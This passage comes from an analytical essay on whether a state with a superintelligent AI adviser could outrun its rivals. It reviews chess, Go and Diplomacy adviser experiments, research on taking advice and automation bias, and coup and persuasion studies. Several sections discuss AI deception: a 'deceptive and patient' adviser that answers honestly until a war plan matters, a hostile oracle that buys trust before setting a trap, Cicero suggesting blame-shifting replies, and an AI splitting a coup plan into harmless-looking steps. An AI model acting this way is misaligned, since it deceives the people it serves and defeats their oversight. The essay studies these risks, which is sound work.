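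Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn from wide ranges. In 2,024 of them, the leader's income reached at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years. Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of these, or 96 per cent. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80, and the loop between use and learning drove 2.

These counts depend on the ranges chosen, so they are not probabilities. The range for self-improvement ran from −0.30 to 0.50, which by itself put self-improvement in about five-eighths of the draws. On that estimate, roughly 78 per cent of the runs with self-improving AI reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others.

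The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human workers, but an advised actor has no AI workers. The model measures use by the number of AI agents per person, which is zero for this state, so both loops that depend on use stop. In an appendix that relaxes the assumption of full replacement, a decisive advantage remains possible, but the benefit of deploying more agents shrinks towards zero when they do little of the work compared with people.

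One could adapt the model by replacing its agents with people who follow AI advice. Recordings of their work would improve the advice, better advice would attract more followers, and the extra income would buy tools and factories. The state could meet the conditions for the second and third routes in this way, but only until it ran out of workers, whereas agents can multiply as long as there is hardware to run them. If Davidson and Hadshar's tenfold figure is roughly the ceiling for human labour, these feedback loops would stop well short of a hundredfold gap.

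Self-improvement doesn't require agents, since the adviser could tell engineers how to build a better adviser. Sytsma derives the upper value of about 0.5 from an estimate that automated research would make software progress four times as fast. At that rate, a twofold lead in technology would become about sevenfold in two years. If engineers working from advice made progress only 1.5 times as fast, the same formula gives about 0.09, and the twofold lead would grow to only 2.3-fold in the same time. The 1.5 is a guess, and a superintelligence's research ideas might speed progress up far more, but engineers would still have to run every experiment. A better adviser would face the same limits on what people can build.

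The timescale is another problem for the state. Runs with self-improving AI took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap, and runs without it usually took longer. The model also compares income per person in two economies that start equal, but a hundredfold gain would only bring this state level with the rest of the world.

Rivals could interfere long before that. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. Restricting the leader's computing hardware and slowing its research prevented the hundredfold gap in only 6 per cent of cases with self-improving AI. Without self-improving AI, the same measures worked in 68 per cent of cases, and stronger ones in 93 per cent. The model leaves out alliances and military power, so it can't show whether the state would use its new weapons to break such a blockade. But rivals could easily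 put economic pressure on a mid-sized state that imports its chips and machine tools, and if its growth depended on human workers, they could start late and still succeed.

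## Game experiments with advised players

The estimates of tenfold output and of a self-reinforcing lead both rest on guesses about how much a superhuman adviser would improve what people do. Researchers can measure this improvement in chess and Go, where programs that beat every human have existed for years. They can pair such a program with a weak player and measure how much of the program's strength the pair keeps when the weak player makes most of the moves.

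### Four moves from a champion

In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) tested what a chess player gains from a handful of expert moves. The motivation was cheating, which is harder to catch when a player rarely takes help. Both players were copies of the program Stockfish, weakened to a rating of 1500, about the level of a human somewhat past the beginner stage. A full-strength copy, rated 3190 and better than the world champion, followed the game and could replace a few of White's moves with its own. A win scores 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, and each figure in the table is an average over a million games.

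| Most moves replaced | At random moments | When the gain passes a fixed threshold | When waiting promises less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.515 | 0.515 | 0.515 |
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | – |
| 5 | 0.585 | – | – |

Under the threshold rule, a helper that can suggest only one move does so the first time its move would raise White's expected score by about 0.2 over what White would probably play. The rule in the last column also uses 100,000 stored games to estimate the best gain still to come, and the helper waits if that gain is larger. Keren tried this rule only with helpers that could suggest one or two moves.

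An average score *p* corresponds to a rating advantage of

d = 400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p)).

One well-timed move is therefore worth about 150 rating points, and four are worth about 400. Only 10 of those points come from White's right to move first. Four moves, perhaps a tenth of White's moves in a game, close nearly a quarter of the 1,690-point gap between the weak program and its helper.

Timing mattered more than the number of moves replaced. Five replacements at random moments gave White about 60 points, less than half of what one well-timed replacement gave. To choose its moments, the helper had to see every position and predict what White would otherwise do. The cabinet in the example could copy this only by reporting to its adviser constantly, including on decisions that ministers think they can handle themselves. If ministers consult it only when they feel unsure, they will still make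 the blunders they feel sure about, though they should do better than if they consulted it at random.

Humans would probably gain less than these programs did. Keren compared games between programs with games between people and found that people scored about 0.08 less on average from equally good positions, because they make slips and run short of time. Subtracting this lowers the value of one move from about 150 points to 90, and the value of four moves from about 400 to 270.

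The two sides also started out equal, unlike the state and the rest of the world. If four advised moves add 385 rating points against any opponent, an advised 1500 player could play evenly against an unadvised player rated about 1885, but would score only about 8 per cent against one rated 2300.

### When the best move is bad advice

Replacing a single White move at a random moment did not help White. In most positions White's own move was probably good enough, but a strong move can also do harm if the player who receives it can't continue the plan. Chess players who copy a computer's recommendation often have this problem. For example, a sacrifice that wins by force may lose if the player doesn't find the next six moves.

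*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) describes chess programs built to allow for a weaker partner and tests them in two team games. In the tag-team version, a coin toss before each move decides whether the strong or the weak member of the team makes it, and the two can't consult. In "hand and brain", the strong member names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak member chooses the move. The weak partner was Maia, a program trained to imitate human players, here those at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. The opposing team paired another copy of Maia with Leela, an open-source program based on DeepMind's AlphaZero and playing at a rating of about 3050.

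The three new programs adapted to Maia in different ways. The first looked ahead using only Maia's evaluations of moves and positions. The second simulated the next two turns under each possible result of the coin tosses and picked the move with the best average outcome. The third was a copy of Leela trained further on games played by mixed teams. The table gives each program's share of the points, with draws counting half. For hand and brain, Hamade and colleagues report the second and third programs' figures in two places, and the figures differ slightly.

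| Program | Tag team, against Leela's team | Hand and brain, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead with Maia's judgement | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Simulates the next two turns | 66.5% | 55–56.5% | 14% |
| Leela with further training | 55% | 55–56% | 12.5% |

All three lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess but beat it when each side had a weak partner. In the best tag-team result, a program about 315 rating points weaker than Leela when playing alone achieved the equivalent of a lead of about 120 points. Weakness alone doesn't explain this, because when the researchers replaced the strong partner with a second copy of Maia, the team scored only 7.5 per cent.

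The gain came on the weak players' turns. In the tag-team games, the simulating program gave up an average of 1.37 percentage points of winning probability per move, slightly more than Leela's 1.16. But its partner gave up only 3.37, compared with 4.21 for Leela's partner. Some of that difference came from setting traps for the opposing Maia. A version that only tried to make the opposing Maia blunder scored 62.5 per cent, and one that only tried to help its own partner scored 57 per cent.

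This supports the claim that an adviser can do better by fitting its plans to the people who will carry them out. It also suggests that an adviser could exploit the weaknesses of the enemy's people, and perhaps gain more that way than by helping its own side. But the program that did best had an exact model of the weak players. When Hamade and colleagues replaced Maia with programs imitating 23 particular people, and gave the adviser only a general model of players at about that level, its median score fell to 53.3 per cent. With a quite different kind of weak partner, a weakened version of Stockfish, it scored 44 per cent, worse than Leela, which made no allowance for its partner.

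A government can't give the adviser an exact model of its own civil service, let alone an enemy's. The adviser would have to build one from records and correct it when orders went wrong. A superintelligence might do this very well, but its advice would probably be worst in the first few months, and the state has only 24 months.

### Advice in a game of alliances

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players set in Europe before the First World War. Unlike in chess, hardly anyone can win without allies. Players negotiate in private, then write their orders secretly and reveal them at the same time, so a promised ally may attack instead. A player wins by holding more than half of the 34 supply centres.

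Meta's program Cicero, released in 2022, plays Diplomacy and negotiates in ordinary language. Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned it into an adviser in *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users’ Strategy*, showing people the moves and messages Cicero would have chosen in their place. They ran twelve games with 41 people in total. Each game had two to five human players, and Cicero also played against them. Some of the people were veterans, while others had never played and didn't know the rules. Every turn, the researchers randomly assigned each person to receive advice on moves, advice on messages, both or neither.

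People ignored most of the advice.

| | Move advice accepted | Message advice accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 32.6% of 872 | 6.3% of 1,413 |
| Veterans | 6.4% of 2,807 | 3.4% of 2,912 |

These rates probably understate the influence of the advice. Players often reworded a suggested message or used one of several suggested orders. Veterans said the suggestions often matched what they already planned. The advice may also have helped players who rejected it, by showing them a threat they had overlooked.

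The researchers then used a regression to estimate how advice affected the number of centres a player gained each turn, allowing for the player's country, experience and stage of the game. Receiving both kinds of advice helped most, and novices who received both did as well as veterans. In five games where novices received both kinds, only one player was eliminated, though three or four usually are in a single game of Diplomacy. In the four games without an elimination, the novices finished with more centres than they had started with.

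The effects were small, however. Having no advice lowered a player's result by about 0.05 centres a turn. Over the 26 or so turns each person played, this would add up to 1.3 centres, compared with the 18 needed to win. The regression also seems to treat experience and advice as separate effects that add together. If so, novices with advice only matched veterans without it, and a veteran with the same advice would still be ahead of them.

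Twelve games are too few to support firm conclusions. The data cover 1,070 turns, but turns in the same game are not independent, since one betrayal can affect all the turns after it. Switching the advice on and off from turn to turn makes the comparison fairer, but it may also hide part of the benefit. A player who receives a good plan in one turn can still be following it in the next, even if that turn is classed as unadvised in the regression.

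Cicero itself won eight of the twelve games, but this is a poor measure of how much is lost when Cicero advises a person instead of playing. If each of the 41 people played once, Cicero had 43 of the 84 seats. It would then have won about six games if every seat had the same chance, and luck alone would give it eight or more about one time in five. The humans also had move advice only part of the time and mostly didn't follow it.

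Advice on messages alone was associated with worse results. Cicero is close to optimal at choosing moves, but good human players still negotiate better, so it was not a superhuman adviser on negotiation. In one game, a player running Italy seized Warsaw from Russia, and Russia demanded an explanation. Cicero suggested replies that feigned innocence and shifted the blame. The player ignored them, asked Turkey to support the army in Warsaw, and held the city.

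Players complained that the advice didn't fit their alliances. Someone who wanted to befriend a neighbour might be advised to attack it, because the program recommended what would suit Cicero and couldn't take instructions about broader aims. Gu and colleagues list this as a limitation, and a superintelligent adviser would surely avoid it. The veterans' reluctance to take advice may be harder to overcome. They rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from a program that plays better moves than they do, and cabinet members are also veterans in their own field.

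### What professionals learned from Go programs

People can also learn from a superhuman player and then play better without its help. Go has the best records of this, because professional games are on file back to 1950 and superhuman programs arrived at a known time. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation.

*Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2020) examined 1.3 million moves by Korean Go professionals from January 2014 to March 2020. It compared each move with the one that Leela Zero, a strong Go program, chose in the same position, using the program's estimates of the player's chance of winning after each. On average, the estimate was about 3.5 percentage points lower after the human's move. This gap barely changed in the year and a half after AlphaGo's victory, when players could see only what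 the program had played. It fell clearly after October 2017, when the release of Leela Zero and similar tools let players see how a program rated each alternative and how it would answer each reply.

Some of the delay may be the time it takes to absorb a new style. However, professionals who couldn't use the new programs because they were doing military service didn't improve. They presumably also practised less overall, so this comparison is also imperfect, but together the findings suggest that players learned much more from explanations than from examples.

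*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) scored 5.8 million moves played between 1950 and 2021. The quality of play was fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply from 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave known sequences earlier in the game. Moves that left known sequences were on average 0.61 points worse than other moves on the researchers' quality index before the programs arrived, and 0.09 points worse afterwards.

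The players seem to have picked up some of the judgement behind the programs' moves, since memorising the programs' favourite openings can't explain all of the improvement. About 60 per cent of human moves differed from the program's choice, and those improved too. So did replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line, and moves after the twentieth, by which point 99 per cent of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before.

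But in the Korean games, the professionals improved only in the first 50 moves, and a professional game lasts about 216. They were no better than before from the 51st move to about the 140th, where humans fall furthest behind the programs. The fighting in those moves may be too complicated, and vary too much between games, for people to learn lessons they can apply to other games.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, also tried to extract such lessons directly, by looking inside AlphaZero for patterns of activity that went with particular plans in chess. They kept a pattern only if it carried information absent from human games and another program could learn to use it. They then showed four grandmasters positions that illustrated these ideas. In one, most strong players would capture a pawn or piece on the side of the board where they were attacking,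 but AlphaZero withdrew its queen to regroup on the other side. After studying AlphaZero's moves, all four grandmasters found more of its choices in such positions. The study had only four players and compared their scores before and after, so ordinary practice could explain part of the gain. The players were also among the best in the world, so the result is weak evidence about a minister of average ability.

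If officials learn in the same way, they could become better planners as well as better informed, and would need the adviser less often for routine decisions. The state's rivals would see only what it did, as the professionals saw only AlphaGo's moves in 2016, and might learn little until someone leaked the reasoning. However, Go players can test a new idea dozens of times in a month and find out within hours whether it worked, while a foreign ministry gets a few important negotiations a year and may never know why one succeeded.

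### What board games leave out

These programs are strong partly because the rules of their games never change. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, which was possible because a computer can reproduce the game perfectly. Nobody can replay a trade war a million times, so an adviser has to reason from a thin and biased record. A rival can also change the rules, by closing a market or inviting in a new ally. In one respect, fixed rules make games understate what an adviser could do, because the state's adviser might invent a weapon nobody has a defence against. A chess program can't invent a new piece, so the scores provide very little evidence about the effect of new technology.

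In chess, the advised player also carries out each suggested move immediately and without error. If each of the four replacement moves in Keren's experiment had an independent 70 per cent chance of being carried out, and White otherwise played its own move, the average score would drop from 0.907 to about 0.82. That is still a large advantage, but the calculation assumes that a failed order leaves the situation unchanged, and a half-finished attack usually makes it worse.

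The helper in chess also sees the whole board. In Diplomacy, players can see every army and hide only their intentions. The state's enemies would hide their forces as well as their intentions, and some reports from its own side would be late or false. If the adviser therefore identified the decisive moment three weeks late, its advice would not be much better than advice given at random times.

Finally, chess pieces and Diplomacy armies obey any legal order. Even in Diplomacy, nobody has to raise taxes to pay for the armies, and a player who betrays an ally faces no revolt at home. A player only has to win over up to six rivals, who have all agreed to play, while the state would have to win over far more people. The small amount of politics in Diplomacy was still enough to make message advice the least accepted kind in the experiment, and the only kind associated with worse results when players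 received no other advice.

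## Experiments on following advice one cannot check

Players in the Diplomacy experiment rejected most of the advice they received, although they had only a board game to lose. The cabinet would have to risk an army or an alliance on advice whose reasons it might not be able to follow. Whether it should take that risk depends on how well it can check the advice before acting. Ministers might take the risk even if it were unwise, depending on how people treat advice, especially from machines.

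### Ways to check advice

| Way of checking | Example | What a disloyal adviser could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | A mathematical proof | Waste some of the staff's time |
| Cheap trial | A new chemical process | Hide a fault that appears only at full scale or after years |
| Track record | Monthly forecasts | Answer honestly until a question matters enough |
| Outcome only | A single war plan | Recommend a plan that fails |

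In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) draw similar distinctions for someone whose oracle may want them to fail. They are most interested in answers that the user can judge only roughly. If the oracle is either loyal or hostile, an answer that looks fairly good is probably much better or much worse than it looks. In one of their examples, someone designs a bridge in a simulator with the oracle's help. Every change seems to be an improvement, but one introduces a hidden weakness.

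Most strategic advice mixes these types. Staff officers can check a war plan's fuel consumption and tide tables, but not its prediction that a neighbour will stay neutral. The state could also carry out a plan in stages, such as taking one island before attacking the mainland, to test the plan before going further. But the first landing would warn the enemy, so a plan that depends on surprise can't be tested this way.

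### Small questions and large ones

The cabinet could test its adviser on small questions before trusting it with a large one. Suppose ministers think the adviser may be loyal and able, loyal but unreliable, or deceptive and patient, giving good answers until a bad one would do the most damage. They ask ten small questions, and all ten answers turn out to be right. They can then apply Bayes' rule, multiplying the starting probability of each possibility by the probability of ten right answers if it were true, and rescaling the results to add up to 100 per cent.

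| Kind of adviser | Chance before the test | Chance of getting a small question right | Chance after ten right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal and able | 60% | 95% | 85% |
| Loyal but unreliable | 30% | 60% | Under 1% |
| Deceptive and patient | 10% | 95% | 14% |

The test nearly rules out an unreliable adviser, but it makes a deceptive one more likely, because a patient deceiver passes as easily as a loyal adviser does. The chance that the next small answer is right rises from about 85 to 95 per cent. If the cabinet then asks for a war plan, a deceiver would make sure it failed, while the other two kinds of adviser would get it right as often as they do a small question. The chance that the plan is good therefore rises only from 75 to 81 per cent, and a thousand more successes would barely change it. The starting figures are invented, but no such test changes the odds of a loyal and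 able adviser against a deceptive one, which here stay at six to one.

An oracle's early answers are better evidence of its loyalty if a hostile oracle would lose something by giving them. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which a player opens two of many doors, with a suggestion from the oracle before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A loyal oracle names the great prize first, but a hostile one never would, because nothing it did later could cancel out so large a gain. A player who finds the great prize can therefore trust the next suggestion. Now suppose one door hides a trap that works only if the player opens it second and does more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle would then give away the great prize to earn trust, and the player could no longer tell it from a loyal one.

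A war plan could be that kind of trap. The state might first demand something very valuable, such as a cheap new source of energy, but an adviser that expected to gain control of the whole country could give it away and still expect a net gain.

Miller and colleagues also point out that a chess player in a nearly lost position should follow even an oracle that is probably hostile. A state losing a war might reason the same way, but the state in the example is secure and has a lot to lose.

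A good record may not win the adviser the cabinet's attention, because generals and officials compete for it too. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence* (Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues, 2021), 802 people in seven experiments bet on black or white over 20 rounds, choosing each time between two computer-controlled advisers. One always reported the evidence truthfully. The other was truthful when the participant had chosen it, but when the participant had ignored it and the evidence was weak, it recommended the less likely colour. Participants increasingly chose this second adviser, although it was no more likely to be right.

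The trick works because people notice when a contrarian turns out to be right. The mathematical model behind the experiments multiplies each adviser's influence by the square of the probability it gave to the winning colour, then rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose an honest adviser with 80 per cent of the influence gives black a 60 per cent chance, while a rival with the other 20 per cent says white is certain. If white wins, the honest adviser's share falls to 39 per cent. An oracle that gives honest probabilities could lose influence in the same way to a general who makes bold predictions.

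### Chess with dishonest advisers

Miller and colleagues proposed studying such problems with chess programs. A player would receive advice from a much stronger program, the oracle, which would be either loyal and trying to make the player win, or disloyal and trying to make it lose. The player would know only the probability of each. It would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then keep that move or switch to one the oracle suggested. The players would be programs at first, so that they could learn from millions of games, and humans could take their place later. One aim was to find the probability of loyalty below which players do best to ignore the oracle. A threshold of 40 per cent would be worse news than one of 20 per cent.

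The paper is a proposal and reports no games, but it explains why the task would be difficult for both kinds of oracle. A hostile oracle has to suggest moves that look good and fail only several moves later. If it gives too much good advice first, the player may reach a position they can win without further help. A loyal oracle has to find strong moves that also look strong, since perfect play can seem bizarre to people.

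*Deception Chess*, a series of informal games among members of an online forum, used a similar setting with human advisers. In the first game, a fairly weak player had one honest and two dishonest advisers, rated roughly 700 points above him, and didn't know which was which. He beat a program of intermediate strength, but afterwards he gave one of the dishonest advisers a 70 per cent chance of being the honest one.

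The dishonest advisers had given mostly good advice early on to build trust, and the program collapsed before they could exploit it. One of them talked the player out of a queen move by inventing a danger. The danger turned out to be real, so the move would have been a blunder, and the honest adviser had supported it. Later the honest adviser proposed a pawn advance that he thought would lead to an easily won endgame. It involved a sacrifice, so the others were suspicious and the player chose something else. The player said he found it much easier to judge suggested moves than to think of them himself.

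In the second game, a beginner with advisers rated about 1900 lost. Short of time, he captured a rook on a dishonest adviser's suggestion and lost his queen, although the honest adviser insisted that the capture was a terrible mistake. He later said he had been sure the dishonest adviser was lying. The organiser never held a third game, and two games can't show how often people would spot bad advice. The advisers were also far from superhuman. The games do show that a player can benefit from advisers without knowing whom to trust, at least when the gap in skill is moderate and the player has time to think.

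### How far people follow advice

Psychologists usually study advice with simpler tasks. In a judge-adviser experiment, a participant estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise their own. If the participant first estimates a distance at 300 kilometres, sees an estimate of 400 and settles on 340, the weight of advice is 0.4, because they moved 40 per cent of the way to the adviser's estimate.

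*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved their estimates 32 per cent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37 per cent when the description was neutral and 48 per cent when it suggested the advice would be good. Age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. An earlier review put the typical figure at 20 to 30 per cent, according to *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025).

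As *Context of advice* points out, moving halfway is right only if the adviser is exactly as reliable as the person receiving the advice. If their errors are independent and average out to zero, the best weight is

w = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_a²),

where σ_c is the typical size of the cabinet's errors and σ_a that of the adviser's. If the adviser's errors are a tenth the size of the cabinet's, its advice should get a weight of 0.99. With a weight of 0.48, the cabinet would still be left with about 52 per cent of its original error, compared with 10 per cent if it simply adopted the advice.

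Such discounting may be sensible outside the laboratory. *Behavioural responses to advice contexts* argues that people live in a world where too much trust can be very harmful, as it can be for a cabinet that can't rule out a deceptive adviser. People may also discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion better than the reasons for someone else's. If so, they may discount a superhuman adviser heavily because its reasons are so hard to follow. Someone estimating a distance can also choose a figure between their own and the adviser's, but a cabinet that follows half of a war plan may do worse than if it had followed all of it or none.

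People sometimes treat machines differently from human advisers. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion. People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some bad ones, were less willing to bet on it than people who hadn't, even if they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the opposite, algorithm appreciation. In one experiment, participants gave the same advice a weight of 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm and 0.30 if they thought it came from other people. These findings are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. But Logg's team also found that American national security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate.

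### Officers and machine advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries used advice in a military task. Participants had seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether the source had finished its testing and training.

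People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, while more knowledge makes them more selective about when to trust it. But changing an answer was sometimes the right choice, and the rates seem to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the participant. The participants were also members of the public, not officials.

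Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people of similar age from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, the cadets showed less automation bias, which means relying on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. They switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the comparison group. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as AI background.

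The cadets failed to follow correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials, and the public in 45.1 per cent. Kahn and colleagues count this as algorithm aversion, but the figures probably overstate it. They say they analysed only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the numbers of trials, 516 and 1,592, are close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice. The trials may therefore include rounds in which the participant already agreed with the correct advice, and keeping the answer in those rounds would not show distrust.

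The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the source was described as extensively tested, while that description made little difference to the public. The state might therefore be able to train officers to trust advice in proportion to the evidence for it. But identifying an aircraft has a right answer, which participants could see for themselves in the easier rounds, and officers can't check a war plan that way.

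Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, asked more senior people about larger decisions. In October 2023 he showed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges descriptions of AI systems for strategic decisions, whose features varied at random. The officers trusted a system more if it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left some control to humans and was under international oversight. A state's secret adviser can't have international oversight, and a bid for domination may well involve killing. However, the experiment measured what officers said about trust, and they could behave differently in a crisis.

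People have died both because crews trusted an automated system too much and because they trusted one too little. In 2003 two accidents with Patriot missiles killed three people, partly because an automated system misidentified aircraft and crews were used to relying on its settings. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner, according to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. A review cited in that paper found that people make more automation errors with a machine that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. Officers who had seen the adviser succeed for a year might therefore stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues warn that even knowledgeable users can make obvious errors in this way.

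### Reluctant experts and willing leaders

An expert may not use a strategy even when it has been proven to work. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes testimony from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero. He also played against Diplodocus, a Meta program for a version of the game without conversation. When Diplodocus played Germany, usually a land power, it built fleets and attacked Scandinavia, leaving its border with France weak. This was very effective, partly because most players of France didn't see a German navy as a threat and so didn't attack.

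Zijlstra copied some of the program's ideas, such as heading for easily defended regions when under attack, and they helped him keep pace with it for much of one tournament. He still won't play the full German opening, which he finds "uncomfortably committal". He suspects it would improve his average result, but he hates the thought of throwing away a game he would otherwise have done well in.

He is only one player, but a cabinet would have even more reason to feel this way. A Diplomacy player who loses a game with a risky strategy can make up for it in the next ten, but a state that loses its army may not get another chance. Professional poker players, who play thousands of hands, were more willing to change. After the program Libratus beat leading professionals in 2017, bets far larger than the pot became much more popular at high stakes. Good players had avoided such bets because they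 associated them with bad play.

Some leaders already say that they consult AI. In August 2025 Swedish prime minister Ulf Kristersson told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he often used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat for a second opinion. That October Major General William Taylor, commander of the US Eighth Army in South Korea, told reporters that he was using a chatbot to improve his decision-making. Records obtained by New Scientist showed that Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT why small firms were slow to adopt AI. These cases show that leaders are willing to ask AI for advice, but a person who asks for a second opinion still makes the decision, and none of the three men described following a recommendation that he didn't understand.

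Armed forces use AI advice on a much larger scale. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin describe the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help American forces find targets. With it, twenty people in one US Army corps matched the performance of a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. But most of this advice is about what is located where, which other sensors can often confirm. Advice on whether to fight is harder to confirm, and leaders are held personally responsible for that decision. Lushenko expects that leaders who went to war on a machine's advice and failed could face anything from censure to removal.

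### Understanding or obeying

A cabinet that insists on understanding every step loses much of the adviser's advantage. If thirty decisions must be made in sequence and ministers spend three weeks on each, they will use 90 of the 104 weeks in the state's lead. They will also reject any plan whose reasons they can't understand, however good it is. A loyal adviser could reduce this loss by looking for the best plan that ministers can check. Such a plan might be far better than anything the state's own generals would devise, but the rivals' generals could also understand it once they saw it begin, and start preparing a response.

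Ministers who drop this requirement can act much faster while still signing every order. But if they would sign whatever the adviser wrote, they have handed over the decision, perhaps without noticing, and only the adviser's loyalty protects them. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that people can delegate too much thinking to a machine, even when the evidence contradicts the machine. The cabinet would face a similar choice over a design for an autonomous agent.

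The cabinet could compromise by following unexplained advice where failure would do little harm and demanding reasons for everything else. The adviser could then run the railways and choose the next experiment without long explanations. But a bid to dominate every rival would almost certainly include a few steps that the state could neither test easily nor reverse, such as disarming a nuclear power. For those steps, the cabinet would have to either settle for a weaker plan it understood or follow the adviser's plan without understanding it.

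## Evidence on persuasion, negotiation and the need for allies

A cabinet that accepts its adviser's plan still needs soldiers to march, engineers to build, allies to open their ports, and perhaps voters to re-elect the government. Any of them can refuse. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and a group of officers seized Berlin with several thousand troops. Kapp fled four days later, after civil servants ignored his orders, the central bank refused to pay him any money, and a general strike shut down the city.

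### The power to refuse

Selectorate theory tries to explain how rulers keep the support they need. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, defines the selectorate as everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A leader can give coalition members private rewards, such as money and posts, or provide public goods that benefit everyone, such as roads. Private rewards become expensive when the coalition is large, so leaders who need many supporters put more effort into good public policy.

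Suppose the selectorate has S members, the coalition has W, and the government has revenue R to hand out. A supporter who defects to a challenger has a W/S chance of a place in the new coalition, where each member would receive R/W. Defecting is therefore worth R/S on average, and matching that for every member costs the leader R × W/S. A junta that needs 1,000 of 100,000 possible supporters can keep them with 1 per cent of its revenue. If a bid for domination needs the willing help of 50,000 of those people, keeping them takes half the revenue.

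An adviser could reduce what allies can demand by finding plans that need fewer willing people, or by training replacements so that nobody is indispensable. But new recruits would lack the practice that many jobs require. The political scientist Jessica Weeks has objected that senior figures in autocracies often keep their own power when a ruler falls, which would make them less loyal than the theory predicts. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, dispute the theory's statistical support, arguing that the technique used to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy biased the results.

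People outside the coalition can rebel. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that a leader's response to this threat depends partly on where the government's money comes from. Governments that rely on oil or foreign aid, which require little work from citizens, tend to become more repressive, while other governments are more likely to offer public goods. An advised state belongs in the second group because its gains come from people's work. A state with autonomous agents would be more like one that relies on oil.

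In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar share Amodei's worry that AI that can do the work of soldiers and officials would free leaders from needing other people's cooperation. They describe three dangers: AI workforces loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and exclusive access for a few people to powerful abilities such as weapons design and strategic planning.

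An AI that only gives advice provides no workforce, but a secret loyalty could still matter. If the AI were secretly loyal to one minister, it could slant its answers to the whole cabinet. Exclusive access is also dangerous, because the owner could learn exactly how to organise a coup, though they would still need people willing to take part.

The adviser might avoid refusals by dividing the plan into steps that look harmless. One clerk transfers a battalion, another changes a guard rota, and neither sees a reason to object. This could work until the plan requires an order whose purpose is obvious. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow had tanks in the streets, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

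### Persuasion trials

The adviser could also help the state win people over. Most evidence on how well AI does this comes from text chats about politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and those whom the AI had tried to persuade were compared with a control group. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points on average, and models told to provide facts and evidence moved it by 10.6.

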